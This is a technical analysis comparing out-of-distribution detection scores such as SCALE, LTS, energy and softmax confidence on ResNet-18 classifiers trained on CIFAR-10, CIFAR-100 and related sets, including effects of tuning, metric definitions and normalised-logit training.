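Each paper that introduced a scaling method reports results with its own choice of networks, OOD datasets and tuning. Kim and colleagues reran the main methods on one ResNet-18 checkpoint for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, following the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol. SCALE and LTS have a lower AUROC than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and a higher one on CIFAR-100, where almost all of the gain is on far-OOD data.

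### Average results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The table gives AUROC and then FPR@95, averaged over the six OpenOOD test sets for each training set. FPR@95 here is the share of OOD images accepted.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.51% / 51.72% | 77.95% / 80.53% |
| Max logit | 89.55% / 40.74% | 79.46% / 79.41% |
| Energy | 89.64% / 40.38% | 79.48% / 78.91% |
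| SCALE | 86.21% / 44.13% | 80.64% / 76.17% |
| LTS | 78.82% / 48.59% | 81.26% / 73.65% |
| AdaSCALE-A | 87.71% / 43.03% | 80.79% / 76.44% |
| AdaSCALE-L | 83.08% / 46.57% | 81.64% / 73.37% |
| Absolute values and anti-coherence | 91.62% / 40.68% | 79.38% / 79.77% |

The ranking of the scaling methods nearly reverses between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. LTS and AdaSCALE-L, which multiply the logits by r², are the worst on CIFAR-10 and the best on CIFAR-100. A plausible reason is that r tends to be larger for out-of-distribution images than for in-distribution ones on the CIFAR-10 network, as Guglielmo and Masana found for most percentiles, and that r² is more sensitive than exp(r) to relative changes in r when r is below about 2. With p = 0.65, which Kim and colleagues used for SCALE and LTS on CIFAR-10, r cannot exceed 2.86.

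The anti-coherence method is the only scaling method in the table that beats softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 by AUROC. The feature ratio seems to contribute little to this result. Kim and colleagues tuned the method and chose p = 0.5, which keeps r between 1 and 2, and a penalty weight of 12. With that weight, a difference of 0.1 in anti-coherence changes an image's factor 3.3-fold, more than r can over its whole range. On CIFAR-100, the method does slightly worse than plain energy.

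Kim and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few training images per class for the network to learn discriminative features. They point to MNIST, which every method detects with an AUROC of 96% to 99% for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but only 74% to 82% for those trained on CIFAR-100, although neither training set contains digits. But CIFAR-100 also has ten times as many classes that a digit could resemble, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of images per class.

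### How AUROC can fall while FPR@95 improves

On CIFAR-10, SCALE lowers AUROC by 3.3 points compared with softmax confidence but improves FPR@95, lowering it by 7.6 points. FPR@95 depends only on the share of OOD images that score above a single threshold near the bottom of the ID scores, whereas AUROC also depends on how those images rank against ID images.

Suppose an ID image has a max logit of 14 and r = 2, and two OOD images have max logits of 9 and 2, both with r = 2.5. After SCALE, the ID image scores roughly 103 and the OOD images score roughly 110 and 24. The OOD image at 24 still scores lowest, and a low threshold still rejects it. The one at 110 now scores above the ID image, which lowers AUROC but leaves FPR@95 unchanged if the detector was already accepting it.

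The published TinyImageNet figures fit this account. Every OOD image below the threshold scores lower than at least 95% of ID images, so AUROC and FPR@95 together limit how the accepted OOD images can rank. With softmax confidence, a random CIFAR-10 image scores higher than an accepted TinyImageNet image between 77% and 81% of the time. The range is 72% to 77% for energy and 66% to 71% for SCALE. For LTS it is 54% to 58%, only slightly better than chance.

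The lower FPR@95 comes from switching from softmax confidence to energy, not from scaling. The switch cuts the average from 51.72% to 40.38%, and adding SCALE raises it to 44.13%. Among the CIFAR-10 tests, scaling improves FPR@95 over energy only on Places365, where it falls from 44.03% to 42.23% with SCALE and 41.18% with LTS, but AUROC gets worse in both cases.

A second set of results shows how those high-scoring OOD images hurt detection. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports three-run averages for ResNet-18 on the same benchmark. Its softmax results match those of Zhang and colleagues, who count OOD as the positive class, so its FPR@95 is almost certainly the reversed version, meaning the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images.

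| OOD data, CIFAR-10 as ID | OOD accepted: softmax confidence | OOD accepted: SCALE | ID rejected: softmax confidence | ID rejected: SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.86% | 56.73% | 53.08% | 81.78% |
| TinyImageNet | 58.84% | 50.77% | 43.27% | 78.87% |
| MNIST | 16.08% | 6.28% | 23.64% | 48.69% |
| SVHN | 58.41% | 55.86% | 25.82% | 70.17% |
| Textures | 58.76% | 52.93% | 34.96% | 80.54% |
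| Places365 | 56.38% | 42.23% | 42.47% | 70.57% |

On all six datasets, SCALE has the better FPR@95 under Kim and colleagues' definition and the worse one under the reversed definition. For an operator who wants to keep 95% of ordinary images, SCALE works slightly better than softmax confidence but not as well as energy. Using SCALE to catch 95% of unfamiliar textures would mean rejecting four in five ordinary images.

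*AdaSCALE* used OpenOOD's tools for tuning and probably also uses the reversed definition of FPR@95. If so, when its near-OOD FPR@95 is worse than that of softmax confidence, the cause is OOD images with very high scores, not ID images with low ones.

### TinyImageNet as OOD data

The next table takes the TinyImageNet results from Kim and colleagues' reruns. Each cell gives AUROC and then the share of TinyImageNet images accepted.

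| Method | CIFAR-10 classifier | CIFAR-100 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 86.73% / 58.84% | 80.11% / 75.54% |
| Energy | 86.44% / 48.25% | 80.51% / 74.91% |
| SCALE | 82.58% / 50.77% | 80.47% / 74.66% |
| LTS | 75.10% / 54.35% | 79.87% / 75.27% |
| AdaSCALE-A | 83.65% / 50.79% | 80.52% / 75.61% |
| AdaSCALE-L | 77.94% / 53.45% | 79.93% / 76.36% |
| Absolute values and anti-coherence | 89.04% / 47.15% | 81.61% / 73.84% |

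On the CIFAR-100 classifier, SCALE improves AUROC over softmax confidence by 0.36 points, but energy without scaling improves it by 0.40, so the feature ratio adds nothing there. On both classifiers, anti-coherence has the highest AUROC of all the methods Kim and colleagues tested, including those that use training data.

The comparison somewhat favours the tuned methods because the benchmark's OOD validation images also come from TinyImageNet, although from 20 classes that the test excludes. A setting that suits those images will probably suit the test images too. Even so, SCALE and LTS perform worse than softmax confidence on the CIFAR-10 network.

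The changes in AUROC from adding SCALE look quite different on SVHN and Textures.

| OOD data | CIFAR-10: SCALE minus softmax confidence | CIFAR-10: SCALE minus energy | CIFAR-100: SCALE minus softmax confidence | CIFAR-100: SCALE minus energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | −4.2 | −3.9 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| The other CIFAR set | −5.7 | −4.6 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| SVHN | −5.6 | −6.2 | +5.8 | +2.5 |
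| Textures | −5.6 | −5.0 | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| MNIST | +1.4 | −0.6 | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Places365 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +1.0 |

On CIFAR-100, the gains over softmax confidence are concentrated in the digit and texture datasets, and more than half of the SVHN gain comes from using the energy score. LTS shows the same pattern more strongly, gaining 7.8 points on SVHN and 4.4 on Textures but losing 0.2 on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, scaling hurts detection on SVHN and Textures about as much as on the near-OOD sets. So the common description of scaling as good at far-OOD detection and weak at near-OOD detection fits the CIFAR-100 network but not the CIFAR-10 one.

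### Which differences exceed the spread between runs

Kim and colleagues tested one checkpoint per training set, so their tables do not show how much the results vary with the random seed. Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times. They tested GradNorm and ASH, the immediate predecessor of SCALE, but not SCALE itself. GradNorm is closely related to norm scaling because its score, the norm of a gradient at the final layer, equals the L1 norm of the features multiplied by a term for how far the softmax is from uniform. The table gives mean AUROC and standard deviation.

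| Method | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-10 far-OOD | CIFAR-100 near-OOD | CIFAR-100 far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 80.27 ± 0.11 | 77.76 ± 0.44 |
| Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 80.91 ± 0.08 | 79.77 ± 0.61 |
| ReAct | 87.11 ± 0.61 | 90.42 ± 1.41 | 80.77 ± 0.05 | 80.39 ± 0.49 |
| ASH | 75.27 ± 1.04 | 78.49 ± 2.58 | 78.20 ± 0.15 | 80.58 ± 0.66 |
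| GradNorm | 54.90 ± 0.98 | 57.55 ± 3.22 | 70.13 ± 0.47 | 69.14 ± 1.05 |

On CIFAR-10, softmax confidence, energy and ReAct are too close to rank. ASH is more than 12 points below softmax confidence, far outside the spread, and GradNorm is not much better than chance. GradNorm multiplies a softmax term by the feature norm, which can evidently ruin a usable term on this network. But GradNorm reaches a far-OOD AUROC of 90.25% on an ImageNet ResNet-50, so the failure depends on the network as well as the score.

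Ding and colleagues report that SCALE averages 82.62% on near-OOD data and 86.46% on far-OOD data over three CIFAR-10 runs, 5.4 and 4.3 points below softmax confidence. They give no standard deviation for SCALE, but if it varies as much as ASH, the standard error of a three-run mean is about 0.6 points for near-OOD data and 1.5 for far-OOD data, so both differences are probably real. Over all six datasets, their SCALE results average 85.2%, the same as Guglielmo and Masana's and one point below Kim and colleagues'.

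On CIFAR-100, SCALE's far-OOD average in Kim and colleagues' reruns is 3.8 points above softmax confidence and 1.7 above energy. The lead over softmax confidence is many times the spread between runs. The lead over energy is about three times energy's standard deviation, and Guglielmo and Masana also found SCALE ahead of energy, so that lead is likely to replicate. SCALE's near-OOD lead over energy is 0.1 points, no larger than the variation between runs.

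These standard deviations are a conservative guide to whether two methods differ. All the post-hoc methods score the same networks, so a run with poor results for energy is likely to have poor results for SCALE too, and the gap between them should vary less than either result.

The absolute figures are less reliable than the differences. Kim and colleagues report a near-OOD average of 86.4% for softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, 1.6 points below Zhang and colleagues' three-run mean. None of those three runs can be more than about 1.4 standard deviations, or 0.35 points, from their mean. So if Kim and colleagues used one of those three checkpoints, some part of the evaluation must have differed, such as how they resized the images or which images they removed. Their CIFAR-100 near-OOD result is similarly low, while their far-OOD results agree with the three-run means.

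### Why the gains are smaller than on the six-dataset suite

On the older suite, Xu and colleagues' SCALE raised AUROC by 4.8 points over softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 and by 16.4 on CIFAR-100. The most obvious explanation for the difference between suites is the test data, since the older suite has no near-OOD sets and includes some easy far-OOD ones.

SVHN, Textures and Places365 appear in both suites, so they allow a direct check. The table shows the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution, averaged over these three datasets only.

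| ID data | Network and source | Softmax confidence | Energy | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101, Xu and colleagues | 58.1% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Kim and colleagues | 57.9% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101, Xu and colleagues | 83.0% | 83.6% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, Kim and colleagues | 79.7% | 78.2% | 73.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the two networks perform almost identically without SCALE, but SCALE halves the error on the DenseNet and raises it on the ResNet. On CIFAR-100, SCALE cuts the error by about 36 points on one network and 6 on the other, compared with softmax confidence. Image preparation may differ slightly, and OpenOOD removes Places365 images that overlap with the CIFAR classes, but neither seems likely to explain gaps this large. Near-OOD data lowers the benchmark averages on CIFAR-100, but the choice of datasets can't be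 the main reason the gains shrink.

**Resizing artefacts.** Zhang and colleagues left out a resized version of TinyImageNet for the same reason as LSUN-Resize, but they don't mention iSUN. Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments give indirect evidence that iSUN resembles LSUN-Resize. The energy score accepted 10.07% of iSUN images and 9.28% of LSUN-Resize images as in-distribution, compared with 40.61% of SVHN images.

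*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) grouped OOD datasets by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. iSUN, LSUN-Resize and LSUN-Crop fell into the same group for all four training sets. LSUN-Crop images are cropped instead of resized, so the grouping may reflect the content of the scenes.

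Artefacts do not make these datasets easy for every detector. On Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, softmax confidence accepted 85.24% of LSUN-Resize images as in-distribution, a slightly higher share than for SVHN. The LSUN sets also do not inflate SCALE's advantage much. Without them, its AUROC gain over softmax confidence is 5.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 15.6 points on CIFAR-100, close to the gains across all six datasets.

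*AdaSCALE* tested a DenseNet-101 on the OpenOOD datasets, which partly separates the effect of the network from that of the benchmark. With this network, SCALE's far-OOD gain over softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 was 1.9 points, whereas with the ResNet-18 SCALE did worse than softmax confidence. Architecture may therefore explain part of the CIFAR-10 difference. On CIFAR-100, the DenseNet's gain was 3.8 points, the same as for Kim and colleagues' ResNet-18 and far less than for Xu and colleagues' DenseNet.

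**Training recipe.** That leaves two networks with the same name and training data but very different gains. Zhang and colleagues train for 100 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that decays from 0.1 on a cosine schedule. Their ResNet-18 networks are slightly more accurate than Xu and colleagues' DenseNets (95.1% against 94.5% on CIFAR-10, and 77.3% against 75.0% on CIFAR-100), so poor classification accuracy does not explain the difference in gains.

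Claros Olivares and Brockmeier provide some evidence that the training recipe affects the ranking of detectors by changing the geometry of the features. They measured how far each network had progressed towards neural collapse and compared this with its detector ranking. Networks with similar geometry tended to have similar rankings, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.68. They also trained a predictor on VGG-13 networks to shortlist detectors, using the geometry and a short description of the set-up that included the training set, and then applied it to ResNet-18. Compared with always using the best fixed choice, the shortlists cut the average shortfall from the ideal detector by 51% on near-OOD data and 84% on the most distant data. The shortlists were only modestly worse when the description left out the training set.

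They did not test SCALE, so this supports the explanation only in general terms. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, call the interaction between detectors and modern training pipelines under-explored. To study it, they benchmarked 21 post-hoc methods with the architecture fixed to ResNet-50. A controlled experiment for norm scaling on CIFAR would train one DenseNet-101 with each recipe and run SCALE on both.

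**Tuning.** The settings that Kim and colleagues' tuning selected on CIFAR-10 have a striking pattern:

- ASH-S, SCALE and LTS all received p = 0.65, the lowest value in the listed grid.
- AdaSCALE received a percentile range of 60 to 65, the narrowest on offer.
- ReAct received the 99th percentile, which clips the fewest features.

In each case, the search selected the weakest setting available. Kim and colleagues list the grid for their ImageNet experiments and seem to have used it for CIFAR-10 as well. As p falls towards zero, Q_p approaches Q and r approaches 1 for every image. SCALE then multiplies all features by the same constant, about 2.7, and its ranking moves close to that of the max logit, which averages 89.55%. Including lower values of p in the grid could probably have recovered most of SCALE's lost AUROC by effectively switching the scaling off.

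The size of SCALE's deficit on CIFAR-10 is therefore partly due to the choice of grid, but a better grid would not obviously turn the deficit into a gain. Djurisic and colleagues recommend the opposite extreme, p = 0.95, for LTS on their CIFAR DenseNets, where it works very well. This contrast is further evidence that the networks differ in a way that tuning can't fix. Tuning on TinyImageNet may also lead to a poor setting for SVHN, but measuring that effect would require results at several values of p.

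### Classifiers trained on TinyImageNet

Far fewer results are available for models trained on TinyImageNet. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier's study is the most systematic, but it omits the plain feature norm, SCALE and SCALE's successors. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100 relabeled with its broader superclasses. For TinyImageNet, they used CLIP distances to place both CIFAR sets, iSUN and both LSUN sets in the near group, Places365 and Textures in a middle group, and only SVHN in the far group.

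Their main measure, AUGRC, is also different. They accept images in order of score, highest first, and track the share of all images that are both accepted and failures. AUGRC is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. In the OOD tests, the failures are the OOD images, and the only ID images included are those the network classified correctly. Rejecting misclassified ID images, which softmax confidence does well, therefore doesn't improve a score's result.

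To compare scores across tests, they used ranks:

1. For each combination of training set, training method, OOD dataset and measure, rank all the detection scores.
2. Apply a Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce.
3. If they do, compare every pair of scores with a Conover–Holm test, which corrects for the number of comparisons.
4. Collect scores that do not differ significantly into groups, and report the best group.

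Ranks keep one test with large numbers from dominating the result, but they discard the size of each difference. A score that is better than another by 0.1 points on most tests ranks above it, even if it is worse by 20 points on the rest.

Of the scores in the study, GradNorm is the closest to norm scaling. NNGuide has a similar form, since it multiplies the energy score by a factor for each image, but it computes that factor from similar training images instead of the norm. Energy and the max logit also depend on the norm through the logits.

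On the VGG-13 networks, softmax confidence was in the leading groups for detecting misclassified ID images. For near-OOD images, energy and the max logit led most consistently, and NNGuide was also often in the leading groups. For far-OOD images, NNGuide led along with CTM and fDBD, two scores based on feature geometry. CTM uses the cosine between an image's features and those typical of a class, so it ignores the feature norm. These patterns cover all the training sets together, not TinyImageNet alone.

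GradNorm was in the leading group for far-OOD detection with the TinyImageNet ViT, where SVHN was the only far-OOD dataset. The study's first abstract described GradNorm as consistently competitive on ViTs, but in the later version its basic form is in only one leading group. It is in four when the researchers restrict each feature vector to the main directions of variation in its predicted class, so the norm may be more useful once that step has removed irrelevant features.

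Earlier tests of other norm-based methods are inconclusive. Haas and colleagues' plain feature norm did poorly on a ResNet-18 trained on TinyImageNet, and much of the gain from Ravikumar and Roy's Norm-Scaling came from noise images.

*RankOOD* (2025) describes TinyImageNet as ID data, but this label is probably a mistake, so the paper may not offer a direct comparison. Its softmax confidence results average an FPR@95 of 54.82% on near-OOD and 35.43% on far-OOD data, exactly the figures Ding and colleagues list for ImageNet-200.

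ImageNet-200 is the closest substitute for TinyImageNet. On it, Zhang and colleagues found that ASH had a higher far-OOD AUROC than softmax confidence (93.90% vs. 90.13%) but a lower near-OOD AUROC (82.38% vs. 83.34%). Both differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Guglielmo and Masana reported an average AUROC of 90.3% for SCALE, compared with about 87.4% for softmax confidence in Zhang and colleagues' results. SCALE may well help a TinyImageNet classifier too, but no direct test has been found.

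### Training with normalised logits or features

The results so far come from networks with ordinary cross-entropy training. LogitNorm changes the loss by dividing the logits by their own L2 norm and a temperature τ before the softmax:

loss = −log softmax(z / (τ|z|)) for the correct class.

The network can then no longer lower its loss by making all the logits larger. T2FNorm does much the same to the feature vector. ELogitNorm, the method Ding and colleagues propose, replaces the norm with the average distance from the feature vector to the boundaries between the predicted class and each of the others:

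D(h) = average over other classes j of |(w_top − w_j)·h + b_top − b_j| / |w_top − w_j|.

Suppose three classes have the weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with no bias. An image with features (5, 1, 1) has a norm of 5.2 and an average boundary distance of 2.8. An image with features (5, 4, 1) has a larger norm, 6.5, but is nearly as close to the second class as to the first, so its average distance is only 1.8. LogitNorm divides the second image's logits by 6.5, while ELogitNorm divides them by 1.8.

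Ding and colleagues argue that LogitNorm pushes features towards the origin and squeezes them into a few directions. Their measurements support the squeezing, since variation along many directions nearly vanishes. Their theoretical argument is weaker. It relies on the logit norm being roughly proportional to the feature norm, with a lower limit set by the smallest singular value of the weight matrix. A ResNet-18 has 512 features and only ten CIFAR-10 logits, so the features can change in at least 502 directions without affecting the logits, and the lower limit fails in those directions. Also, if biases are negligible, doubling the features doubles both the logits and the divisor, so the loss stays the same and does not directly push features to shrink.

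The effect on detection is nevertheless large. The table gives Ding and colleagues' AUROCs for CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| OOD data | Cross-entropy: softmax confidence | Cross-entropy: SCALE | ELogitNorm: softmax confidence | ELogitNorm: SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 81.3% | 91.1% | 90.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 88.9% | 84.0% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| MNIST | 92.6% | 90.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
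| SVHN | 91.5% | 84.9% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| Textures | 89.9% | 83.9% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Places365 | 88.9% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 94.2% |

ELogitNorm raises SCALE's AUROC by 9.7 points on near-OOD data and 10.5 on far-OOD data, which removes its disadvantage completely. But softmax confidence improves as well, and afterwards SCALE is only 0.4 points ahead on far-OOD data and level on near-OOD data. (Ding and colleagues print a near-OOD average of 92.89% for softmax confidence, but their two near-OOD results average 92.41%, compared with 92.36% for SCALE.)

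SCALE probably adds so little because softmax confidence already reflects the feature norm in these networks. The calibration results support this. On undivided logits, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 26.7 points for ELogitNorm and 58.7 for LogitNorm. Since both networks are about 94% accurate, gaps that large must come mostly from underconfidence. The softmax is then far from saturated, so a longer feature vector visibly raises the confidence. In an ordinary network, many confidences are so close to 1 that the norm can barely change them.

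On CIFAR-10, the older LogitNorm works just as well with softmax confidence, scoring 92.33% on near-OOD and 96.74% on far-OOD data in Zhang and colleagues' three runs. The standard deviations are below 0.1, so the gains of 4.3 and 6.0 points over cross-entropy are among the clearest in the benchmark. Ding and colleagues argue for ELogitNorm mainly because other detectors also work with it, whereas LogitNorm badly degrades ReAct. They criticize T2FNorm for not showing this compatibility, but at least one other detector benefits from T2FNorm, since Liu and Qin's NCI improved substantially on a network trained with it.

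Normalised training, like scaling, hurts near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100. With softmax confidence, ELogitNorm raises far-OOD AUROC from 77.76% to 84.51% but lowers near-OOD AUROC from 80.27% to 79.68%. LogitNorm raises far-OOD AUROC to 81.53% and lowers near-OOD AUROC to 78.47%. The near-OOD drops are small but larger than the variation between cross-entropy runs.

ELogitNorm is also slightly less accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 after 100 epochs, the training length that Ding and colleagues specify for the CIFAR experiments, with 94.47% against 95.06%. After 200 epochs the two are equally accurate. Getting usable probabilities from an ELogitNorm network also requires dividing its logits by D(h) at test time, which cuts the calibration error from 26.7% to 1.8%.
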